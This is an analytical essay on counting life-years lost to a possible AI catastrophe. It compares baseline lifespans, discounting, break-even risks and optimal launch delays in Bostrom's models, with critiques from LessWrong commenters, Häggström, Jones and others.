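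Diminishing value has a smaller effect. If we apply Bostrom's medium curve, with a curvature of 0.26, to undiscounted years, we get the ratio of about 14 found earlier.

| How later years count | L1 compared with L0 |
| --- | --- |
| In full | 35 times |
| Discounted at 1.5% a year | 2.5 times |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 1.8 times |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 1.5 times |
| Diminishing value, low curvature (0.15) | 20 times |
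| Diminishing value, medium curvature (0.26) | 14 times |
| Diminishing value, high curvature (0.35) | 10 times |
| 3% discount and medium curvature | 1.5 times |

Discounting also limits how much a long life can count. At 3 percent, even an endless life is worth only 33.3 years, so no value of L1 can dominate the average. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom noted that the fuller models, which include both adjustments, don't always favor an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. Bostrom's curve for diminishing value has no upper limit. On the medium curve without discounting, a billion years would still be worth about 300,000 times as much as 40 years.

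A 3 percent discount rate is a strong assumption, since a year of life a century from now then counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. The formula already accounts for the chance of dying before then, so the discount reflects only a preference for earlier years. If extra years have diminishing value, an analyst should apply the curve to each lifespan before averaging. At an s of 10 percent, the mixed baseline is then worth 2.3 times L0, whereas applying the curve to the 176-year average would give 3 times L0.

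Even the smallest ratio in the table may be too high for some people. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If they were considering only their own years, their refusal would mean that the extra centuries raised the value of their lives by about 1 percent at most. But it seems more likely that they would also object to risking everyone else's lives, in which case their refusal wouldn't show that the extra years are worth so little.

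### What an estimate should report

An estimate of life-years lost to an AI catastrophe should give the figures for L0, L1 and the mixed baseline, and state the s behind the mixed one. For the running example, it could read:

If AI killed all 8.2 billion people alive and every year of life counted equally, the loss would be about 330 billion life-years measured against ordinary lifespans and 11.5 trillion measured against lifespans of 1,400 years. If people had a 10 percent chance of the longer lifespan without the catastrophe, and otherwise an ordinary one, the expected loss would be 1.44 trillion life-years.

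The estimate should also specify what prevents the catastrophe in the comparison world, because an s of 10 percent might be too low if alignment research prevents it and too high if a ban does. Giving the figure for each lifespan alone lets readers who prefer another value of s calculate their own average.

An estimate meant to inform a decision should also give the value of s at which the decision would change. Suppose a funder would support a project only if each death it prevented saved at least 100 years of life. If L1 is 1,400 years, the project qualifies when s is above about 4.4 percent. The funder then only has to judge whether s is above or below that figure.

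## Counting gains and losses against the same lifespan

A total of life-years lost covers only the case where AI kills people. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence also has to count the years people gain if it works. If both counts use the same baseline, the result is the same whether that baseline is today's life expectancy (L0) or the longer lifespan aligned AI might bring (L1).

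### Why the baseline cancels out

The simplest decision in Bostrom's 2026 paper is between launching superintelligence immediately and never building it. If nobody builds it, people have L0 years left on average. If somebody launches it, everyone dies with probability p, and otherwise people have L1 years left. The launch therefore changes the average remaining lifespan by

(1 − p) × L1 − L0

At a 10 percent risk, the running example gives 0.9 × 1,400 − 40 = 1,220 years per person, or about 10 trillion life-years across 8.2 billion people. This calculation needs no baseline, because it subtracts one world's average lifespan from the other's.

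People more often think in terms of deaths and benefits, and then they have to decide how many years each death costs. Suppose an analyst measures deaths against L0. Everyone who dies loses 40 years and everyone who survives gains 1,360, so the launch is worth

0.9 × 1,360 − 0.1 × 40 = 1,224 − 4 = 1,220 years

If the analyst measures deaths against L1 instead, each death costs 1,400 years. Those 1,400 years include the 1,360 that a successful launch would have added. The analyst therefore has to credit the launch with 1,360 years for everyone, including the people it kills, before subtracting the deaths:

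1,360 − 0.1 × 1,400 = 1,360 − 140 = 1,220 years

Any other baseline, B, gives the same answer. Measured against B, launching averages (1 − p) × L1 − B, and never building gives L0 − B. Subtracting one from the other cancels B.

The answer is wrong if the analyst changes baselines partway through. The table shows the apparent change in average lifespan, in years, at three levels of risk.

| Method | 10% risk | 50% risk | 100% risk |
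| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete comparison | 1,220 | 660 | −40 |
| Deaths measured against L1, gain left out | −140 | −700 | −1,400 |
| Gain for everyone, deaths measured against L0 | 1,356 | 1,340 | 1,320 |
| Gain for survivors only, deaths measured against L1 | 1,084 | −20 | −1,400 |

Leaving out the gain makes a launch look bad at any risk above zero. The 140 years are what people would gain if safety research removed the 10 percent risk without delaying the launch. Using them to argue against ever building superintelligence compares a risky launch with a perfectly safe one, which a ban would not provide.

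Counting the gain for everyone while measuring deaths against L0 credits people who die with 1,360 years they never receive. If extinction were certain, this method would still show a gain of 1,320 years.

The last row has the opposite problem. It counts the gain only for survivors and then subtracts 1,400 years for each death, so it subtracts the extra 1,360 years twice for each person who dies. The error is fairly small at low risk, but it makes the launch look harmful once the risk reaches about 49 percent, when the launch would raise the average lifespan at any risk up to 97 percent.

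### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the value of p at which launching leaves the average remaining lifespan unchanged. Setting (1 − p) × L1 equal to L0 gives

break-even risk = 1 − L0 / L1

With L0 at 40 years and L1 at 1,400, this is about 97 percent. It falls to 80 percent if L1 is 200 and to 33 percent if L1 is 60.

Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent for an L1 of 1,400, and from 33 to 67 percent for an L1 of 60. Better lives therefore change the result most when AI medicine adds only a few years.

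These figures assume that everyone who survives the launch gets L1. If survivors had only a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lived 40, they would live 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the break-even risk would be 25 percent.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a very small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,400 years, the formula justifies a risk of at most about 3 percent per generation. But the commenter is right that repeated gambles add up. If each generation accepted a 3.3 percent extinction risk, humanity would more likely than not die out within 21 generations.

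Some readers took the 97 percent figure to mean a risk that high would be acceptable. Bostrom replied that putting it this way could be "highly misleading." If its assumptions hold, the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed, and gives the thousandth year of a life the same weight as the tenth. The diminishing-value curve from the previous section lowers the break-even risk to 93 percent, and a 3 percent discount rate lowers it to 44 percent.

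In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones had already found that longer lives greatly increase the risk worth taking. He compares worlds with and without advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Using it raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

Extra money is worth less to people who are already rich, and in Jones's main cases it can improve a year of life only up to a limit. Growth alone therefore justifies little risk. Jones puts the highest tolerable risk at 4.9 percent under a standard assumption about how quickly extra money loses value, and at 1.9 percent if it loses value faster. Even infinite consumption would raise these figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

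If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits for 10 percent growth rise to 29.0 and 26.5 percent. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both affect how long people live. The limit on what money can buy doesn't apply to longer lives.

The break-even formula accounts for most of this jump. Jones discounts future years at a net rate of 1 percent, so a life with a 1 percent annual death rate is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years, and a life with a 0.5 percent rate is worth about 67 years. The break-even risk is therefore 25 percent before counting any extra consumption. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

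Jones's model includes people who are not yet born, so it is not person-affecting. It also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the tolerable risk.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Never building superintelligence and launching it immediately are not the only options. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The initial risk is p0, and it falls by a constant fraction, g, each year. In continuous time, the rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). The annual death rate is m0 = 1/L0 before the launch and m1 = 1/L1 after a successful one. If the launch happens after t years, the average remaining lifespan is

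E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the L1 years they then have. The average is highest after a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

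Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, so that it is 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Then r is about 0.105, and

t* ≈ (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × (0.025 + 0.105) / (0.025 − 0.0007)] ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. The table repeats the calculation with other lifespans.

| L0 | L1 | Best delay | Risk at launch | Average remaining years |
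| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 10.8 years | 6.4% | 52 |
| 40 | 200 | 2.5 years | 15.3% | 161 |
| 40 | 1,400 | 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 |
| 40 | Unlimited | 5 months | 19.2% | Unlimited |
| 80 | 1,400 | 6.6 years | 10.0% | 1,167 |

A longer L1 shortens the best delay, but the effect shrinks as L1 grows. Raising L1 from 60 to 200 years cuts more than eight years off the delay, while raising it from 1,400 years to infinity cuts only three months.

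When waiting begins, the risk is 20 percent, and safety research is reducing it by about 2.1 percentage points a year. With L1 at 1,400 years, that reduction adds 29.5 years to the average lifespan for each year of waiting. But 2.5 percent of people die each year, and 80 percent of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch, so these deaths subtract 28 years. People also live through the year of waiting itself, which adds one year.

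If L1 were ten times as long, the lower risk would add 295 years and the deaths would subtract 280. Both effects grow in proportion to L1, so making L1 longer barely changes which is larger. The year of waiting stays the same size, so it matters a great deal when L1 is 60 and the other two effects are only 1.3 and 1.2 years, but it is almost negligible when L1 is 1,400. For L1 above 1,400, the best date depends mainly on whether safety research reduces the risk faster than people die.

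Bostrom's appendix makes a similar point about the quality of life. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the current risk were below a certain limit, which is about 19 percent in this example. Someone who expects an enormous benefit from a successful launch has a strong reason to wait when waiting makes success more likely.

As L1 grows, the best delay levels off, but the years of life at stake keep increasing. Each percentage point of risk at launch means an expected loss of 0.6 years per person if L1 is 60, 14 years if it is 1,400 and 140 years if it is 14,000. A longer L1 therefore strengthens the case for safety research that doesn't postpone the launch, but it does little to support a longer delay.

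A longer L0 supports a longer delay because fewer people die during the wait. Doubling L0 from 40 to 80 years raises the best delay from eight months to 6.6 years. An error in L0 can therefore affect decisions about timing more than a large error in L1.

Choosing the wrong L1 can still reduce the average lifespan. If people expected an L1 of 60 and so waited 10.8 years, but it turned out to be 1,400, the average would be about 10 percent lower than it could have been. If they expected 1,400 and so waited only eight months, but it turned out to be 60, the average would be about 7 percent lower.

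The eight-month delay itself raises the average by less than one year compared with an immediate launch. Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. In this example, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a permanent ban would lower the average by about 1.1 years, which is more than the delay adds.

Higher initial risks justify longer waits. With a 50 percent initial risk and the same 10 percent annual progress, the best delay is 9.4 years. Launching sooner is better if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. A LessWrong commenter who recreated the model found a mistake in Bostrom's table of delays. With a 95 percent initial risk and 1 percent annual progress, the best delay is about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 in the table.

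Another concern was that people who followed the calculation might wait forever. The average person alive next year will also have about 40 years left, so redoing the calculation then might give the same delay again. This doesn't happen if the risk keeps falling, because each new calculation starts from a lower risk. In the running example, people launch once the risk reaches 18.6 percent, whenever they do the calculation.

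The best launch date also depends on how many years a person has left. At the same 20 percent risk and rate of progress, a delay of about four years is best for someone with 60 years left, while an immediate launch is best for someone with ten, even if the risk is as high as 48 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would usually shorten the delay, since the old and sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

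Bostrom's fuller models add other considerations one at a time. In the 20 percent case, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, immediate launch becomes best. Adding diminishing value then makes a delay of about 1.1 years best.

Another version separates the years before superintelligence is technically possible from any pause afterward. In the first period, researchers make moderate progress on safety because they don't yet have the system they need to study. Once they have it, progress is rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, until the easier problems run out. Bostrom calls the resulting strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many cases the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready, and it can even be worth reaching that point sooner.

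### Whether people could live longer without superintelligence

The best delay is very sensitive to L0, so the chance of life extension by other means matters. DaystarEld, a LessWrong commenter, asked why Bostrom gave no probability for it when the paper models safety progress in detail. On this view, the main tables implicitly set that probability close to zero.

Another commenter replied that Bostrom had covered this in a section on changing death rates. There, he assumes the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year when superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone launches it. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best pauses become only somewhat longer, because most of the safety gains still come early in the pause and discounting still counts against waiting. With a 1.5 percent discount rate, the best pauses are much longer in cases where the risk stays high.

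DaystarEld answered that this shows what would happen if death rates fell, but not how likely they are to fall. That likelihood matters because a breakthrough could remove most of the reason to launch. In the simple model without discounting, people who already had a life expectancy of 1,400 years would gain no lifespan from superintelligence, so they would do best to keep waiting as long as the risk kept falling.

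Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but did not give a probability. Bostrom wrote that progress had been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. Bostrom also wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, a person-affecting view would favor developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

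When a breakthrough is uncertain, putting the average lifespan into the delay formula can overstate the best delay. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of 440 remaining years raised L0 from 40 to 80, which gives a best delay of 6.6 years. But 90 percent of the possible futures still have the ordinary death rate. If people have to choose a launch date before they know whether the breakthrough will happen, the best delay is only about a year and a half. The chance of a breakthrough would have to be about 50 percent to justify waiting six years. Both figures assume that the breakthrough would lower death rates immediately, so a treatment that was decades away would justify a shorter delay.

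DaystarEld is therefore right that the main calculation should include the probability of a breakthrough. But a small probability changes the best delay by months, and the best delay reaches several years only if a breakthrough is fairly likely.

Other readers objected to treating superintelligence and nothing as the only options. One LessWrong commenter called this a "terribly false dichotomy," arguing that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI tools without building a general, autonomous superintelligence. Better tools could also help people make wiser decisions about later risks. Another commenter preferred to improve human intelligence first and expected smarter researchers to extend lives by centuries.

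These proposals add a third scenario to the comparison. If AI tools helped researchers slow aging by 90 percent, the average person would gain about 180 years of life, and the break-even risk for superintelligence would fall from 97 to 87 percent. In that case, with an initial risk of 20 percent falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to about 14 years. An analyst would also have to subtract any deaths the tools caused from these gains, since specialized AI could help people make new weapons.

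How much this objection changes the result depends on how effective the tools would be. If they raised L0 only from 40 to 50 years, the break-even risk would still be above 96 percent. The evidence on ordinary medical progress supports an increase of about that size, but a gain of more than a century would require treatments that slow aging itself.

### Later generations and consent

Bostrom's calculation includes only people alive now, but they may care about what happens after they die. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them an average lifespan of 1,120 years. Giving up 10 percent of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of 11 years,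 by which time the risk has fallen to about 6 percent.

People who gave up half their life expectancy could wait about 38 years, and the risk would be below half a percent. The commenter found that giving up that much would delay the launch by at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

The commenter called the method crude, and it does not measure how much people would actually give up. But it shows that the argument for launching quickly depends heavily on giving future generations no weight. The same sacrifice also allows a longer wait when L1 is shorter. If L1 is 60, people have much less to lose by waiting, so giving up 10 percent of the best average allows a wait of about 41 years.

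Another objection starts from Bostrom's suggestion that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live 1,400 years then counts as an improvement under the simple model, because the average rises from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this abhorrent.

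The commenter argued that, for anyone who cares at all about future generations, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse than the certain deal, because the deal's survivors could rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the deal should therefore also reject the gamble. The same problem arises at lower risks. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is when the risk is still 32 percent.

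In reply, Bostrom repeated that the simple model was not meant to show which risks are acceptable. Deliberately killing a random part of the population might also be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if both have the same effect on average lifespan. And a lottery that kills most people makes people's lives very unequal, which some people think is bad in itself.

These replies weaken the comparison between the two deals, but accepting them means accepting that the average lifespan leaves out things that matter. No choice of baseline can fix this omission. Measuring deaths against L1 adds 1,360 years to the loss from each death, but it also counts rejecting the deal as a loss of 1,360 years for everyone, so a consistent comparison still favors the deal.

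Häggström would also require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, whatever the effect on average life expectancy. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but surgeons need a patient's permission even when an operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. The comparison therefore makes the paper's omission of consent more noticeable.

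Bostrom made a related point in reply to another critic. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone still has to work out the risks and benefits to inform it. On this view, people would need to know the break-even risk before they voted, as well as how likely the 1,400 years were and how long they could expect to live if they refused.

Häggström doubts that readers will treat Bostrom's paper as mere information. Bostrom can disown its conclusions by saying he was exploring one moral view, but policymakers may still act on them. Häggström therefore holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations to later work that may never appear.

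### Whether delaying a cure harms people

So far, a year lost has counted the same as a year never gained. Many people think taking something away is worse than failing to provide it. If they are right, it matters whether the 1,360 years above L0 already belong to people in some sense.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that slower progress is "a forgone benefit" and not a harm. The first commenter answered that if someone blocks the development of a cancer cure and a patient then dies of cancer, the patient has been harmed, whatever anyone calls it.

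The second commenter compared three parties whom people might blame for a cancer death. A factory that released the carcinogen harmed the patient, who could sue, but a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure and an agency that refused to fund the research did not harm the patient. The first commenter thought force made the difference, so a government that forcibly stops AI companies from developing cures harms patients, just as someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation does.

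But force doesn't explain all of these cases. A surgeon who chooses to walk out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but it is less clear that it harms future patients. The second commenter eventually accepted that a person who dies of the disease is harmed, and argued instead that the disease is responsible. On this view, supporters of regulation have to show that its benefits outweigh the lost progress, but they don't have to meet the higher standard for policies that harm people.

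The surgeon example also leaves out the danger to others. If the operation had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be justified even though the patient would die. With superintelligence, everyone alive could be saved, like the patient, but is also put at risk, like the others in the hospital.

The disagreement is partly about which world to treat as the default. A pause takes away years of life if the default is continued AI development, but only withholds a benefit if the default is a world without superintelligence. The second commenter noted that even describing a pause as a loss of lives makes continued development the default.

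This brings the baseline back into the calculation. Suppose each year lost counts k times as much as a year gained. If L0 is the baseline, launching brings a possible gain of 1,360 years and a possible loss of 40, and the break-even risk becomes

(L1 − L0) / (L1 − L0 + k × L0)

If L1 is the baseline, no outcome counts as a gain. Launching risks a loss of 1,400 years, and never building superintelligence brings a certain loss of 1,360 years. Multiplying both losses by k doesn't change their ratio, so the break-even risk stays the same.

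| Weight on losses | L1 = 1,400, measured from L0 | L1 = 1,400, measured from L1 | L1 = 60, measured from L0 | L1 = 60, measured from L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 94% | 97% | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 97% | 5% | 33% |

The cancellation therefore holds only for people who weigh gains and losses equally. For everyone else, counting the years above L0 as a loss favors launching superintelligence. Measuring against L1 makes an AI catastrophe look worse, but it also makes not building superintelligence a loss of 1,360 years for every person.

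Before anyone has built superintelligence, it is hard to see those years as something people already have. The years depend on a technology that doesn't exist and might kill the people who would gain them. A company that decides not to build it resembles the scientist who retires, so L0 is the more natural baseline for anyone who gives losses extra weight. The case for L1 becomes stronger once a system exists, has proved safe and is treating patients, because a government that switched it off then would be more like the surgeon who leaves in the middle of an operation.

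## Using the same lifespan for other causes and for money values

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis estimated that saving a life-year costs about $9,200, assuming that each victim of extinction would lose 32.5 years. That is about $299,000 for each death prevented. If each victim would lose more years, the same spending saves more life-years, so each one costs less. With a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of living 32.5, the average is about 169 years, and the cost falls to about $1,800 per life-year. If everyone would live 1,400 years, it falls to about $210.

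Counting the longer lives aligned AI might bring seems to move extinction risk far up a ranking of causes. Thornley's donor could save a child from malaria for $4,500, or $75 per life-year if the child has 60 years to live. Lewis's project looks more than 120 times as expensive at $9,200 per life-year, using today's life expectancy, but less than three times as expensive at $210, using the longer lifespan.

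Most of the improvement disappears if the donor uses the longer lifespan for both causes. A child who survives malaria this year may also live to benefit from aligned AI.

### The malaria comparison

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and would come so soon that saving a child who then died in it would achieve almost nothing. Counting only ordinary lifespans, saving the child adds

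0.9 × 60 = 54 years

If s, the chance of the longer lifespan when there is no catastrophe, is 10 percent, saving the child adds

0.9 × (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60) = 0.9 × 194 ≈ 175 years

The child's expected years have risen by a factor of 3.2. The years saved by preventing one death from AI rise from 40 to the mixed baseline of 176, a factor of 4.4. Relative to saving the child, preventing the AI death is therefore about 1.4 times as valuable as before.

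Any remaining effect comes only from the child being younger than the average victim of an AI catastrophe. The chance of a very long life adds a similar number of years for both, which is a bigger proportional gain for someone with 40 years left than for someone with 60. However long L1 is, this effect can't exceed 60/40, or 1.5 times. The risk of catastrophe doesn't change this effect, because a 10 percent risk takes a tenth off the child's years on either baseline.

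The table applies the same reasoning to costs per life-year.

| | Ordinary lifespans | 10% chance of 1,400 years | 1,400 years for everyone who avoids catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing extinction risk | $9,200 | $1,800 | $210 |
| Saving a child from malaria | $83 | $26 | $3.60 |
| How many times as expensive | 110 | 69 | 60 |

Going from the first column to the last makes the extinction project 43 times cheaper per life-year but narrows the gap between the two causes by a factor of less than 2. That factor is above 1.5 because Lewis counted only 32.5 years per victim.

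Disagreement about how much risk a given sum can remove matters far more than the choice of lifespan. One commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* supposed that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that another $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth. This would save 8 million expected lives at $125 each, about 2,400 times cheaper than Lewis's figure implies. The commenter was probably not quite that optimistic, but on those numbers AI safety is easily more cost-effective than malaria charities, even with ordinary lifespans.

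Another commenter, who had worked on a model that gave about £2 per QALY, later thought the true cost should be at least 10 or 100 times higher. When estimates differ this much, a factor of 1.4 will rarely change which cause ranks first.

### When the chances of a long life differ

The factor of 1.4 assumes that the child and the average victim of an AI catastrophe have the same chance of getting the treatments. Malaria mostly kills children in poor countries, who might be among the last to get them. If the child's chance were 2 percent instead of 10, saving the child would add 78 expected years, and the relative value of preventing an AI death would rise by a factor of about 3. If the child had no chance, it would rise by a factor of 4.4.

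But an AI catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries. Anyone who expects them to miss out on longer lives has to lower the average for AI deaths too, so unequal access doesn't justify keeping s at 10 percent for AI deaths while lowering it for malaria deaths.

Age has the opposite effect. If the treatments took 50 years to arrive, most of today's young children would live to see them and most of today's 50-year-olds would not. If a child had a 20 percent chance of the longer life and the average person had a 10 percent chance, saving the child would add about 295 years on average. Switching to the longer baseline would then reduce the value of preventing an AI death, relative to saving the child, by about a fifth.

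The chance of a long life also depends on surviving until the treatments arrive. Suppose an operation gives an 85-year-old five more years. If the treatments are certain to arrive after those five years, the operation is worth five years on either baseline. A 1 percent chance that they arrive in time would add 14 expected years.

Even young children saved from death may not go on to live a normal lifespan. In *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, the charity evaluator GiveWell asks whether its models overstate what some programs achieve. Several of these programs give the same children nets, medicine or vitamin A repeatedly until the age of five. GiveWell assumes in its models that a child saved one year then has an average life expectancy, and that the next year's round saves a different child. If the rounds often save the same child, each one adds less than a normal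 lifespan and does less to raise the child's chance of reaching any future treatment.

The type of AI work makes a more basic difference. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, people had a 19 percent chance of long lives if there was no AI catastrophe, but a 50 percent chance if superintelligence arrived and killed nobody. A child saved from malaria faces the whole range of futures, so saving the child adds about 249 years, compared with 48 on ordinary lifespans. Alignment research that leaves AI's arrival date unchanged saves people in worlds where superintelligence exists, where the baseline might be 720 years. The relative value of preventing an AI death then rises about 3.5 times. A permanent ban would not get this increase. Using different baselines for the two causes is legitimate here because the difference comes from what each action changes.

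### How advocates of aging research count the years

People who want more money for research on aging ran into the same problem, because they hope the research itself will produce the long lives. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* puts the cost of saving a life this way at $0.24 under certain assumptions, compared with about $1,500 for malaria nets. The low figure depends on simple drugs keeping people alive until science defeats aging. A child who sleeps under a net might live until then too, but the comparison leaves out that benefit of nets. A commenter on the forum draft of the article also called its assumption of radical life extension by 2100 "totally unsupported," because the only citation was a survey of machine learning researchers about AI.

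Ascani develops a more careful method in *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*. It starts from escape velocity, the point at which medical progress outruns aging. Ascani assumes that people who reach it have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, about the current risk for someone in their twenties, and so live another 1,000 years in good health. Aging kills about 36.5 million people a year. A project that brings escape velocity one year closer would therefore save

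36.5 million × 1,000 = 36.5 billion QALYs

Adding a few ordinary years to each of those lives would be worth far less. Ascani thinks earlier assessments missed most of the value of aging research because they counted only the extra years at the end of a normal life.

The treatments would not reach everyone at once, but Ascani proves that this makes no difference to the value of an earlier start. Suppose they reach a quarter of people in the first year, half in the second, four-fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. If they start a year earlier, each level of coverage arrives a year sooner, which prevents an extra 1/4, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/5 of a year's deaths in successive years. These add up to one full year of deaths, the same total as if everyone got the treatments on the same day. The proof assumes that the earlier start doesn't change how quickly the treatments spread.

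Ascani's framework also applies the long lifespan to other causes, which the $0.24 comparison does not. Someone saved by a malaria net gains their ordinary remaining years plus 1,000 years multiplied by their chance of reaching escape velocity. A child with 60 ordinary years left and a 10 percent chance would gain about 160 years.

A commenter pointed out that malaria and global catastrophes also deny people the chance of a very long life, so the possibility of such a life doesn't have "very radical implications" for which causes come first. Aging research is still different because it can change the date when very long lives become possible, which saving a child from malaria can't do. Applied to AI, the framework implies that if everyone who avoided a catastrophe would live 1,000 years, bringing that date one year closer would be worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.45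 percentage points.

The same commenter objected that most people would rather be sure of living to 80 than accept a 90 percent chance of dying at 20 and a 10 percent chance of living to 10,000, although the gamble averages 1,018 years. Ascani agreed that this was a good point and planned to address it in a later post. A biologist doubted the 1,000-year figure because treating the known causes of aging might expose others that kill people at 200 or 300. Ascani replied that research would have far more funding by then.

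A project brings escape velocity closer only if nobody else would have made the same progress soon afterward, and artificial general intelligence could make every current project redundant. Ascani, who expected biologists to succeed before AI automated research, mentions this problem only in passing. Someone who uses L1 because they expect superintelligence to cure aging can't also give today's aging research full credit for the same cure.

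### What governments pay to prevent a death

Governments usually compare safety measures in monetary terms. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. Economists either ask people directly or look at their choices, such as what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they require to do dangerous work.

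If the average person would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 people would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That total is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets it at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because of inflation and rising incomes.

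These figures reflect ordinary lifespans because they come from people who expected to live that long. A roofer who asks for higher pay to risk a fall is thinking about a few more decades of work and retirement, and probably not about living for centuries. For someone with 40 years left, $14.2 million is about $355,000 a year, ignoring discounting.

But the official value doesn't depend on how long a person has left to live, so a retiree with eight years left counts the same as a child with 75. Acharya (2024) notes that the department uses one figure nationwide, whatever the age or income of the people a rule protects. Analysts can describe a group that a rule especially affects, but they can't give it a different value.

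### Catastrophe spending on ordinary lifespans

Shulman and Thornley use these values to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

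They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They think it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.

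At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points and $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The calculation uses a lifespan only to work out who benefits. With ordinary life tables, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion. The package passes even if the calculation excludes people born later and any life extension.

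In a footnote, the authors also value each year of life at $100,000. Preventing a catastrophe would save 14.6 billion American life-years, or about 44 per person, and the package would be worth $412 billion. Under this more cautious valuation, the choice of lifespan could decide whether the package is worth its cost. If 80 percent of the benefit again went to people already alive, their share would be about $330 billion, less than the package might cost. A chance of less than 1 percent that they would otherwise live 1,400 years would close the gap, as would a risk reduction of 0.5 points with ordinary lifespans.

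Jones (2025) considers only AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, he asked what risk would be worth taking for AI's benefits.

Jones starts from Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Americans responded by limiting economic activity, which meant giving up nearly 4 percent of GDP. He values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main case, the danger comes in ten years, when the person has only 30 years left, so he reduces the value of the life to $7.5 million.

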